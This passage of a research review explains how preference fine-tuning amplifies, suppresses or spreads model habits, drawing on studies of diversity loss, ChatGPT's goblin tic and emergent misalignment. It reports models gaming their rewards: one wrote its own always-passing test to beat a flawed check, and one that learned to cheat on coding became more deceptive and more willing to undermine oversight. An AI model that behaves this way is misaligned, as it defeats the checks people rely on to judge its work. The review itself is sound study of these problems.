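If raters don't care which printer an answer recommends, the exact solution predicts that a planted preference for one printer will survive, since equal rewards leave the odds unchanged. An uncommon opinion can therefore reach the finished model without any rater favouring it, if the feedback never touches on it. Compassion for animals may be more exposed to feedback, because ordinary requests about farming, food or pests can involve animals.

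### Can fine-tuning bring out a planted motive?

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing amplification. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on text about dispatchers that follow a charter of fair rules, and others on text about dispatchers that maximise profit. They then used SFT to train all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

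The researchers tested two versions of a large model on cases where the motives conflicted. The version trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one trained on documents about profit chose the cheaper crew 92% of the time. Both versions had the same fine-tuning, which brought out opposite motives in them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that models with the same fine-tuning can adopt different values depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand.

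A few contrary examples largely undid the effect. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones favouring profit, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite having been trained on 190 million tokens of planted text. The same number of examples favouring the charter reduced the profit model's rate from 92% to 46%. Even a slight imbalance in real training data could therefore outweigh what a model learned in pretraining.

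Planted habits also faded when fine-tuning didn't demonstrate them. In a second experiment, models were trained on text describing the rules of an invented version of Python, and SFT then demonstrated only half of those rules. The models used the other half less as training went on.

None of these results involves human preferences, but Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with automatic checks on cases where both motives gave the same answer. In one model, the planted text raised charter-following by 34 points under SFT but by only 8 under reinforcement learning. In a version that reasoned before answering, the planted text had already made the charter more influential before reinforcement learning began. That influence then declined slightly, so the training did not amplify the motive.

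Asking the models about their values might not have revealed any of this. In conversation, the model that followed the charter 90% of the time endorsed it about as much as the one that followed it 13% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the reasoning model often worked through the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew.

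## Are minority views lost, and can they be kept?

When training makes one answer more likely, it makes others less likely. This does no harm if the others are mistakes, but on a contested question they may be views that many people hold. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme outcome called preference collapse, in which raters are divided but the trained model almost always gives the answer that one group prefers.

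### Two routes to near-unanimity

Under the standard Xiao and colleagues start from, a model that has to recommend tea or coffee should say tea 70% of the time if 70% of people prefer it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means giving each answer a probability proportional to exp(r). The exact solution of the usual objective multiplies exp(r/β) by the reference model's probabilities, so it meets the standard on every question only if β is 1 and the reference model gives all the answers equally often.

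Suppose β is 1 and the reference model recommends coffee 99 times in 100. If raters are evenly split, the trained model still recommends coffee 99% of the time. If 70% of raters prefer tea, it recommends tea only 2.3% of the time. Better preference data would not help, because the rewards in this example are already perfect. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove the bias.

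They sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B to see how lopsided real reference models are. The reference model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. But they suspect that length explains much of this, since the exact wording of a long answer is far less probable than that of a short one. Two answers that express the same opinion can therefore have very different probabilities, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often a model expresses each opinion.

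Slocum and colleagues show that a model can also give nearly all its probability to the majority's answer when the reference model rates every answer equally likely. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers, their odds are 4 to 1. With β = 0.1, the model's odds become 4^10 to 1, so the majority's answer gets 99.9999% of the probability. In their hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. With the same β and reference probabilities that are again equal, the ideal model would choose a higher minimum wage about 99.996% of the time.

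The smaller β is, the more the raters' majority preference outweighs the reference model's leaning. If the reference model recommends coffee 99% of the time and 80% of raters prefer tea, the ideal model recommends tea 4% of the time at β = 1 and 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1. A β of about 0.23 would match the raters' 80%. But this value depends on the reference model's starting odds and on how the raters split, so no single β can keep views in proportion on every question.

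### Rare in the text or held by few raters

A minority view may be rare in a model's pretraining text, or few raters may prefer it. Training affects these two cases very differently. The invented examples below use the reference model's answers to a question about moss as a stand-in for the pretraining text. Each answer has only one alternative, and β is 0.1.

| | 70% of raters prefer it | 30% of raters prefer it |
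|---|---|---|
| Half of the reference model's answers | Numbered steps for removing the moss: 50% → 99.98% | Telling the asker to search the forum first: 50% → 0.02% |
| 1% of the reference model's answers | Asking what else grows there before suggesting a chemical: 1% → 98% | Advice to keep the moss: 1% → 0.0002% |

The tenth power makes the rare question about other plants the usual answer, but it also nearly eliminates the forum reply, which began as half of all answers. A smaller β strengthens both effects. Developers therefore can't rely on a weak penalty to bring out uncommon views in general, because it brings out only those that most raters favour.

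Raters' views can also differ from the public's, so fine-tuning can make a view that most people hold less common in a model's answers if developers happen to recruit raters who reject it. But a minority view can survive as part of a balanced answer. If most raters prefer an answer that sets out both sides, as many did in the PRISM data, the model may learn to give that answer, and every user would then see the minority's position.

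### How much variety training removes

Researchers mostly measure how varied trained models' answers are, which is easier than measuring whether particular views survive. An early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), found that reinforcement learning from human feedback helped models handle unfamiliar inputs better than supervised fine-tuning did, but made their output less varied.

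In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the loss of diversity through the post-training stages of Olmo 3 7B. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
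|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Think version was trained in SFT on reasoning written by only two other models, and it lost most of its variety at that stage. The Instruct version started from Think's SFT model and regained some variety by training on a broader mixture, but DPO then removed more than a third of what remained. Preference fine-tuning can therefore narrow a model considerably, though SFT may already have caused most of the loss. RL-Zero skipped both SFT and DPO and kept nearly all of its variety.

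The loss was greater on questions about values, with the Think version's answers to PRISM prompts losing 78% of their variety. But using a classifier, Karouzos and colleagues found that Think's answers still contradicted one another more than they agreed, while Instruct's did not. They could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different positions or incoherence. The 78% loss of variety also does not mean that 78% of the opinions disappeared, because answers can become more alike in tone and structure without agreeing on the question.

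Some lost variety is not worth keeping, since removing wrong answers also makes a model's answers more alike. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 83% of the loss of variety remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on one programming test. They also cite *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), which found that preference-tuned models had more variety than others among their high-quality answers. In creative writing, the finished Think and Instruct models beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, although their stories had become much more alike.

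These figures are weak evidence about rare views. A view that appears in 1% of answers has only a 15% chance of appearing in a sample of 16, and Karouzos and colleagues used sampling settings that make unlikely wording even rarer. Training could eliminate such a view with almost no effect on the average.

### Separate weights for variety and closeness

Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty, which equals the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) minus the entropy H(π). Cross-entropy is high when a model gives answers that are unlikely under the reference model, and entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The standard objective multiplies both by β, so developers can't encourage variety without also holding the model closer to the reference model.

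Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight, written here as λ:

maximise E[r(x, y)] + λ H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

For two answers, where a share p of raters prefers the first, the exact solution is

new odds = (reference odds)^(β/λ) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/λ)

Setting λ equal to β gives the standard result. At λ = 1, the raters' odds are used unchanged, so an 80/20 split stays 80/20 if the reference model is evenly split, which Slocum and colleagues call proportional representation. An uneven reference model still has some influence. If it recommends coffee 99% of the time and 80% of raters prefer tea, the fine-tuned model at λ = 1 and β = 0.1 recommends tea about 72% of the time, much closer to 80% than either of the standard results above.

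Changing λ works like changing the temperature, which flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities, but λ acts on whole answers while temperature acts on one token at a time. A high temperature therefore lets in nonsense words that ruin the rest of the answer. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on human comparisons from HH-RLHF and compared methods using three measures of diversity and three of quality. Their method gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with a higher temperature on all nine pairs of measures. Against DPO with more careful sampling methods, it was best on six.

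They also sampled 32 responses to each of 60 political statements and had another model rate how strongly each response agreed. With λ at twice β (λ = 0.2), the responses covered a wider range of positions than DPO's and remained coherent, but the researchers did not compare that range with the views of any population. In the exact solution, an 80% majority would still get 99.9% of the answers at this setting. Answer quality fell as λ rose towards 1, the proportional case, and intermediate values worked best, so proportionality is more a theoretical result than a practical method.

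More variety also has a drawback when a question has a right answer. In a separate experiment with AI-rated preferences, a slightly higher λ raised the share of the hardest grade-school mathematics problems solved within 128 attempts from 49% to 58%, but lowered the share for medium-difficulty problems from 85% to 81%.

### Matching the raters' proportions

Xiao and colleagues remove the reference model from the objective and maximise the average of r(x, y) − log π(y|x). This is Soft Preference Learning with λ = 1 and β = 0. They prove that the log π(y|x) term is the only penalty of its kind, apart from terms that don't affect the solution, that makes the ideal model match the raters' proportions.

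A reference model also keeps the text readable. Most strings of words are nonsense, and a reward model that was not trained on them may not score them low enough. OPT-1.3B trained with the new method wrote unnatural text, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. The researchers therefore set a threshold on reference probability. The new method applies only to answers above it, and the ordinary KL penalty still applies to the rest.

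Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B were both trained with PPO on HH-RLHF. In the best results, the threshold version reduced the divergence between the model's relative preferences and those of the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (about 29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (about 41%). The text stayed readable, but the answers were often about twice as long as after standard training and, as measured by entropy, less varied at every setting.

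The threshold also means that the method can balance answers that are already common but does not help those the reference model seldom gives. Suppose raters like two answers equally, and the reference model gives one 60% of the time and the other 1%. At β = 1, standard training keeps their ratio at 60 to 1. A threshold of 30% removes the reference probability from the formula for the common answer but not for the rare one, so the ratio becomes 100 to 1.

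### Several reward models instead of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward models that disagree in the same proportions as the raters. If 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, reward models with 80% of the total weight should rank A higher. Developers would then fine-tune a language model on each reward. Even if each model always gave the same answer, a system that picked a model at random according to these weights would still show users A 80% of the time and B 20%. The system could also show several models' answers together or let users choose a model.

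The method builds a set of reward models, training each new one on the disagreement that the earlier ones failed to capture. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a set of modest size can come close. The method requires several raters for each pair and a record of how they split, but many preference datasets keep only the majority's choice. It doesn't require identifying the raters or sorting them into groups.

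On four datasets, two to four reward models together matched the raters' splits better than any single reward model could by ranking answers. This comparison is somewhat harsh on the single model, because a Bradley-Terry model can record an 80/20 split in the size of its score gap. It is still relevant, though, because fine-tuning with a small β largely erases that information. Halpern and colleagues had each reward model rank 100 sampled answers and found that the rankings differed, but they did not fine-tune any language models on the rewards.

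This approach helps large minorities most. If 2% of raters prefer an answer and no reward model ranks it higher, the squared error on that pair is only 0.0004, so adding a model for those raters would barely reduce the error. The paper also shows how to remove reward models that disagree too often with the population, which guards against extreme views but could exclude harmless unpopular ones.

Other methods reward rarity directly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, DivPO, which selects training data to preserve answers that are both good and rare in the model's output. But an answer must still score well to be selected, so a view that most raters dislike may be excluded.

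### Noise or disagreement?

These remedies assume that a divided vote reflects divided opinion, but Slocum and colleagues point out that it may also reflect error. Raters disagree on about 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, and researchers believe much of this disagreement is random. Suppose everyone agrees that one answer is better, but raters pick the wrong one 20% of the time through haste or confusion. The data would look the same as a real 80/20 split in opinion. A model that matched the votes would give the worse answer 20% of the time, whereas standard training at β = 0.1 would almost eliminate that answer.

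This is a good reason to favour the majority on factual questions, and Xiao and colleagues want proportional answers only where the response depends on opinion. It is a weaker reason on questions of value, where consistent disagreement isn't error. Asking the same raters again would help to distinguish disagreement from random error, since people tend to repeat their opinions but not their random mistakes.

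A vote can also split because raters find both answers acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), raters could choose more than one answer, and choosing several was the most common response across 321 judgements. If such raters have to pick one and split 55 to 45, training at β = 0.1 from a reference model that gives both answers equal probability raises the majority answer to 88%. The other answer falls to 12%, even though hardly any raters objected to it.

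*Position* (2026) supports efforts to represent diverse values but argues that developers should first set minimum standards, which would rule out many preferences that people actually have. Training a model to represent views proportionally can't enforce such standards on its own, because it treats a minority's cruel preferences the same way as its harmless ones.

### Asking for several answers

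Users can sometimes recover variety without further training. Zhang and colleagues, who also estimated typicality bias, propose verbalized sampling, in which a user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. A model tends to give the most typical joke when asked for one, but when asked for a set with probabilities, it can give a typical set, which may resemble the range it learned in pretraining.

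In a test on poems using checkpoints of Tülu 3 70B, the base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, which is 23.8% of the base model's level. With verbalized sampling, it stayed around 30% throughout, and the model retained 66.8% of the base model's diversity after DPO. Both prompting methods were used on the same DPO model, so much of the lost variety must still have been available to it.

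Another test compared a model's answers with RedPajama, a public pretraining corpus. Asked directly to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet mostly repeated a few, such as California and Texas. When it gave probabilities for the states, the averages over ten trials were close to how often each state appears in RedPajama (a KL divergence of 0.12). Zhang and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for answers below a chosen probability, and lower limits produced more varied writing.

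Verbalized sampling may increase variety more by asking for several answers than by asking for their probabilities. When people rated the variety of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4, ordinary prompting scored 1.83, asking for a list 2.93, and verbalized sampling 3.01. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers.

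These results seem to conflict with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes at the time of use cannot restore lost diversity. But the only change they tested was stopping the model from writing out its reasoning, which did not help. They did not ask for several answers at once. Altering a trained model's weights can also restore some variety. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) did this to six models, and on a word-listing test the share of each model's output taken up by its ten most common words fell by about ten percentage points, from 25.5%.

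Together these results are good evidence that fine-tuning often suppresses uncommon responses without deleting them, but they do not show that every response survives. A diversity score measures how much the answers differ from one another, not whether the base model would have given the same ones. On poems, a third of the base model's diversity was still missing. Listing states is also an easy test for a model that knows them all.

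Opinions may be harder to recover than poems. Liu and colleagues found that models that had learned to favour Democrats usually gave the Democratic answer even when a prompt told them to give the Republican one. Even where a prompt does bring back a minority view, someone who asks an ordinary question will not see it.

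## Why do rewarded habits spread to other contexts?

A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit rewarded in one setting can appear in others where nobody wanted it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this happened in ChatGPT.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed it mentioning goblins and gremlins a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%. The model was using the creatures in metaphors, and the increases didn't yet seem alarming.

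The words became even more common with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that they clustered in answers using "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Its system prompt (instructions that a model receives before the conversation) asked for a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other answers.

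A playful prompt will produce some mentions of goblins without any special training. To find out whether training had made them more common, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers sampled during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the answers containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

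That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But OpenAI found that during training the words also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion.

This would happen if training raised the words' scores by the same amount in every context. Suppose, as a made-up example, that training multiplies the odds of an answer mentioning a goblin by 11 everywhere. If 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of ordinary answers mentioned goblins before, 10% and 0.11% would afterwards. The odds rise by the same factor in both contexts, but goblins remain far more common in Nerdy answers, as they did in ChatGPT.

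A KL penalty would do little to stop this spread. The change in ordinary answers adds only about 0.0016 nats of KL divergence, which at β = 0.1 reduces the reward by less than a thousandth of a point. The penalty also applies only to prompts sampled during training, so a run that used only Nerdy prompts would not penalise the change in ordinary answers at all.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered out training data containing creature words. GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less after the personality was retired. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with Nerdy. Its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions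 of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to avoid mentioning the creatures.

### What the case can prove

Comparing answers to the same task gives good evidence that the reward favoured creature words, though answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Creature words also became more common without the Nerdy prompt, which is good evidence of transfer because the reward didn't apply there. OpenAI did not publish results from a model trained without the Nerdy reward, so the size of the reward's effect is unknown.

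As with "underscore", the preference may have been very slight. In the exact solution at β = 0.1, a preference of about 52.5% would be enough to produce a 175% rise.

We can't tell from this case how rare the habit was originally, because OpenAI gave no figures for how often these words occur in its pretraining data or in the model's answers just before reinforcement learning. The 175% figure compares released products, so it doesn't measure how much any one stage of training amplified the habit. Goblins are presumably common in fantasy fiction and rare in software advice. If so, they resemble sarcasm in the lawn example.

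OpenAI also doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from human raters or from another model. The reward was based on style rather than correctness, so training on it was closer to preference fine-tuning than to training on a verifiable reward.

### "Okay" and "galactic"

Something similar happens with reward models trained on human choices. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with a variant of GRPO on two tasks. One was replying to patients as a counsellor, with a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The other was writing short stories, with a reward model trained on readers' preferences.

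During training, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for. The reward kept rising, but scores on separate tests of quality rose and then fell. On the counselling test, the score peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37.

These are clearer cases of amplification than the goblins, because Baldo and colleagues measured the same model before and after training on a human preference reward. "Okay" went from a rare opening to the usual one within 200 steps. Each step used 512 answers, so even an opening that the model initially used once in a thousand answers would have appeared about once every two steps. But the model had already been post-trained, so its starting rates are weak evidence about its pretraining data.

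Habits also spread to the model's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The story prompts came from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, and the share of the reasoning that mentioned the forum rose from 1% to 59%. The reasoning and the reply are sampled as one text, so GRPO normally reinforces both when the reply scores well.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons, in which the reply without the bad habits was preferred, to the original 30,000 or so, and training again. The newly trained model exploited the new reward model too, mostly through different habits. Having another model look for suspicious patterns during training and write penalties for them worked better. The share of replies opening with "Okay" kept climbing until a penalty covered it explicitly.

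### Does the habit feed on itself?

OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which reward makes a tic more common in the model's outputs, developers use some of those outputs as supervised fine-tuning examples, and the next model produces the tic even more readily.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether such loops strengthen a trait. They trained a first model on a small set of examples to give it one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. They then trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. Another model scored how strongly each displayed the trait, from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if a model in the fourth round or later scored at least 15 points above the first model.

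Training on synthetic documents produced amplification in only 12 of 270 trials. Amplification was similarly fragile with SFT on chat answers, where superstitious optimism grew in some runs with 24 starting examples but almost disappeared with 26. Roe and colleagues repeated one of the successful runs ten times from the same first model, changing only the random seed, and the growth never recurred. Larger samples helped a trait persist, in one case for 20 rounds, but did not make it grow.

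DPO gave a different result. The latest model's answers always counted as preferred and the original model's as rejected, so no human raters took part. Traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings when each round of DPO continued from the latest model, but mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the original model. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even then growth stopped after the second round.

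It makes sense that SFT does not amplify. A model that imitates its examples perfectly shows a trait exactly as often as they do, and imperfect imitation tends to lose some of it. The DPO results are more puzzling. For a prompt with two possible answers, training to the exact optimum would give

new odds = odds in the model the round starts from × (latest model's odds / original model's odds)^(1/β)

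If the latest model's odds are twice the original's and β is 0.1, the final factor is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so a round that restarts from the original model should still produce enormous growth. It mostly didn't, so real training must stop far short of the optimum.

Suppose one round can at most triple an answer's odds, and the original model gives the answer 1% of the time. If every round restarts from the original model, the trained model never gives the answer more than about 3% of the time. If each round continues from the last, five rounds can multiply the odds by 243 and bring the answer to 71%. Roe and colleagues likewise attribute the difference to pressure that builds up in one direction when training continues.

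These results fit OpenAI's account if reward made the creature words more common and SFT then passed the habit on to the next model without necessarily strengthening it.

SFT can also move a habit from one context to another. Suppose 8% of Nerdy answers and 0.1% of ordinary ones mention goblins, and 2.5% of the SFT examples for ordinary questions are Nerdy answers. A model that imitates this mixture perfectly will mention goblins in about 0.3% of its ordinary answers, three times as often as before. Developers often keep only the highest-scoring outputs as examples, which would raise the figure further if mentioning goblins raises the reward. Roe and colleagues did not select outputs this way.

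OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on examples containing creature words, but doesn't say whether it also trained the model with the Nerdy reward before removing that reward. GPT-5.5 therefore doesn't settle the matter, because either the examples or the reward could explain the rise.

The experiments are also much smaller than a company's training runs, with at most about a thousand examples per round in the SFT tests and 12 test questions per trait. In the few SFT runs where a trait grew, the answers usually became incoherent, in one case turning into strings of lucky emoji. Continued DPO made sentences much shorter, but the judge still found most of the answers coherent, so a developer could more easily overlook a growing habit under preference fine-tuning.

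### A word or a character?

"Goblin" may have spread because training raised the word's score everywhere. Or training may strengthen an internal feature that represents a whole character or tone, making everything the model associates with it more likely. The best evidence for the second explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model malicious in general.

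Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they used SFT to train GPT-4o on insecure answers to about 6,000 coding requests. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after SFT on wrong advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and mathematics. One model trained only on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

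The OpenAI researchers also produced the effect with reinforcement learning. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with rewards from a grader model instead of human preferences or automatic checks of a right answer. They instructed the grader to reward inaccurate advice or insecure code. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, yet these rewards were enough to make the model broadly malicious. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training drew on something the model had already learned.

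To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features, each active on particular kinds of text. They trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, which gave 2.1 million features. They then measured the features' activity while the model answered 44 questions, and compared the results before and after SFT on bad advice. They took the thousand features whose activity had increased most, strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o, and picked the ten with the greatest influence on malicious answers.

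In public web text, the most important feature activated most strongly on quotations from morally disreputable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other nine features represented sarcasm, including sarcastic advice and sarcasm in fiction.

A character feature would explain why the behaviour spreads so far. Training on bad car advice could teach a model hundreds of separate mistakes about cars, or it could strengthen one feature that makes all kinds of bad advice more likely, which may be a much smaller change. In pretraining text, characters who give harmful advice also do other things, such as boasting about wanting power. Strengthening the feature would also make the model more likely to do these things, even though no fine-tuning example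 contained them.

A base model can already produce such a character before fine-tuning, since it can write a villain's lines when a story calls for them. After fine-tuning, the character appears in reply to an ordinary question. This change can be easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the malicious behaviour from the model trained on insecure code, and a similar number of good answers about health reduced it to 0.5%.

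The more realistic tests gave milder results. Wang and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but not broadly malicious. Its toxic persona feature still became more active. In another test, the feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the SFT data was bad, even though the model's answers showed no misalignment. Sampling answers may therefore miss the early stages of such a change.

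The spread may also come partly from a weakening of the model's usual character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features became less active in the misaligned models, and that restoring several of them could make the models behave better.

### Where the characters come from

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kinds of text behind such features. They made four open models misaligned through supervised fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger in all four. Strengthening one feature in the largest model made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% after the fine-tuning that caused the most misalignment.

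The developers of these models haven't published their pretraining data, so the researchers searched a million web documents from Olmo 3's pretraining data instead. The features responded most to stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. This doesn't prove that such text created the features. The sample also can't show how rare such text is in pretraining, because it contained equal numbers of documents on each topic.

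Training on the documents themselves did not reliably make the models misaligned. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, from a model that also gave incoherent answers a third of the time. Vetter and colleagues then had another model write questions and answers based on the same documents. SFT on these raised the largest model's rate of misaligned answers to 10.4%, with fewer incoherent answers. At the same learning rate, questions and answers based on randomly chosen documents led to a rate of 4.0%, so the subject matter also mattered.

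One interpretation they offer is that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the role of assistant rather than creating the character. That would explain why examples of an assistant answering questions worked better than stories about villains. But the human-written documents differed from the synthetic answers in wording as well as format, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

None of this work examined ChatGPT's goblins, and OpenAI hasn't published an analysis of the internal features behind them. ChatGPT also started mentioning trolls, ogres and raccoons. Training may have strengthened something broader than the word "goblin", or the Nerdy reward, which favoured creature metaphors in general, may have reinforced each creature directly.

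### How closely a habit stays with its prompt

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recreated part of the case with two small open models. They used SFT to teach the models to say "goblin" under one of 15 system prompts, then measured how often the word appeared under the others. They did the same for sycophancy, short reasoning and cheating on code, training 120 models in all.

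They propose that a model has a default character, the helpful assistant it plays when it has no special instructions, and that this character also influences its behaviour under other prompts. A habit trained under a prompt that produces something close to the default should therefore spread widely. They measured closeness by comparing the model's average internal activity under each prompt with its activity under no system prompt. Habits trained under prompts further from the default tended to stay more confined to those prompts, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

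The table shows the results of teaching the goblin habit with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which is close to the default. For two of the rows, the researchers added a KL penalty for changing the model's answers when it has no system prompt.

| Model and training | Answers with "goblin", same prompt | Answers with "goblin", other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary SFT | 56.0% | 39.4% |
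| Qwen3-4B, SFT with the added penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary SFT | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT with the added penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |

The penalty applied to only one context, yet it stopped most of the spread to all the others. This is good evidence that the contexts share something that training would change without the penalty.

The habit mostly did not spread beyond a more distinctive prompt called Playful Mentor, where its rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under the other prompts. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins also remained concentrated in Nerdy answers, so the two cases are more alike than they first appear.

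Earlier training also affects how widely a habit spreads. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to say "goblin" with no system prompt and then taught it again under another prompt, the average gap between that prompt and the rest fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Training on goblins first also made sycophancy spread more widely when they later taught sycophancy under a different prompt. If GPT-5.5's SFT examples had already made creatures a little more common in ordinary answers, the habit may have spread more easily under any later reward.

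In their reinforcement learning experiment, Qwen3-4B could pass a flawed automatic check by writing its own test that always succeeded. In their tests, the untrained model never did this while giving a wrong solution. After GRPO, it did so in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade it. Adding the penalty on answers without a system prompt cut cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt, including the training prompt, where the penalty didn't apply. The researchers suggest that the model then tried the trick too rarely for reward to reinforce it. An ordinary KL penalty also prevented cheating, but it removed most of the improvement in real solutions.

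Other attempts to confine a habit to one context have not fully succeeded. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to give risky advice only when the prompt contained an invented token. Prompts that resembled the training prompt could bring out misaligned answers without the token. Even prompts that negated the original instruction often did so.

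A rewarded habit can also ruin answers that need a strict format when it spreads. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a model learned by reinforcement learning to write small programs for its own use. Programs with several helper functions passed more tests, so they became more common. A few training steps later, the model was writing such elaborate sets of helpers that none had the name the rest of the system needed.

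### From economics and sport to politics

If training can strengthen a whole character, then teaching a model one harmless preference could change its opinions on other subjects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested this in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* using SFT on GPT-4.1. They wrote 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers in dry academic prose, without mentioning parties or politicians. A judge model then rated the trained models' answers on unrelated subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

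| Training data | Number of examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice focused on diversity and inclusion | 50 | +0.152 |

Some individual answers were extreme. The model trained on right-leaning economics attributed remaining racial disparities mainly to skills and preferences, while the one trained on left-leaning economics defended political violence when asked to make the best case for revolution. Training on a taste for country music also moved answers to the right, while training on a taste for pop, indie and hip-hop moved them to the left. Models trained on right-leaning economics also became slightly more likely to choose "right" over "left" in questions about physical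 directions.

The model seems to have had these associations before fine-tuning. When Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt, its opinions on other subjects tended to shift in the same direction as after fine-tuning, but much less. The associations probably come from pretraining, where views on markets, music and crime occur together in the same people's writing, though nobody has traced them to particular text.

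Tone alone can change a model's opinions and behaviour. Another model, trained on accurate food-safety advice written in the style of a wellness magazine, became more sympathetic to pseudoscience and less likely to challenge users' delusions. Its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Rewarding a style could therefore also strengthen opinions that often accompany it in the pretraining text.

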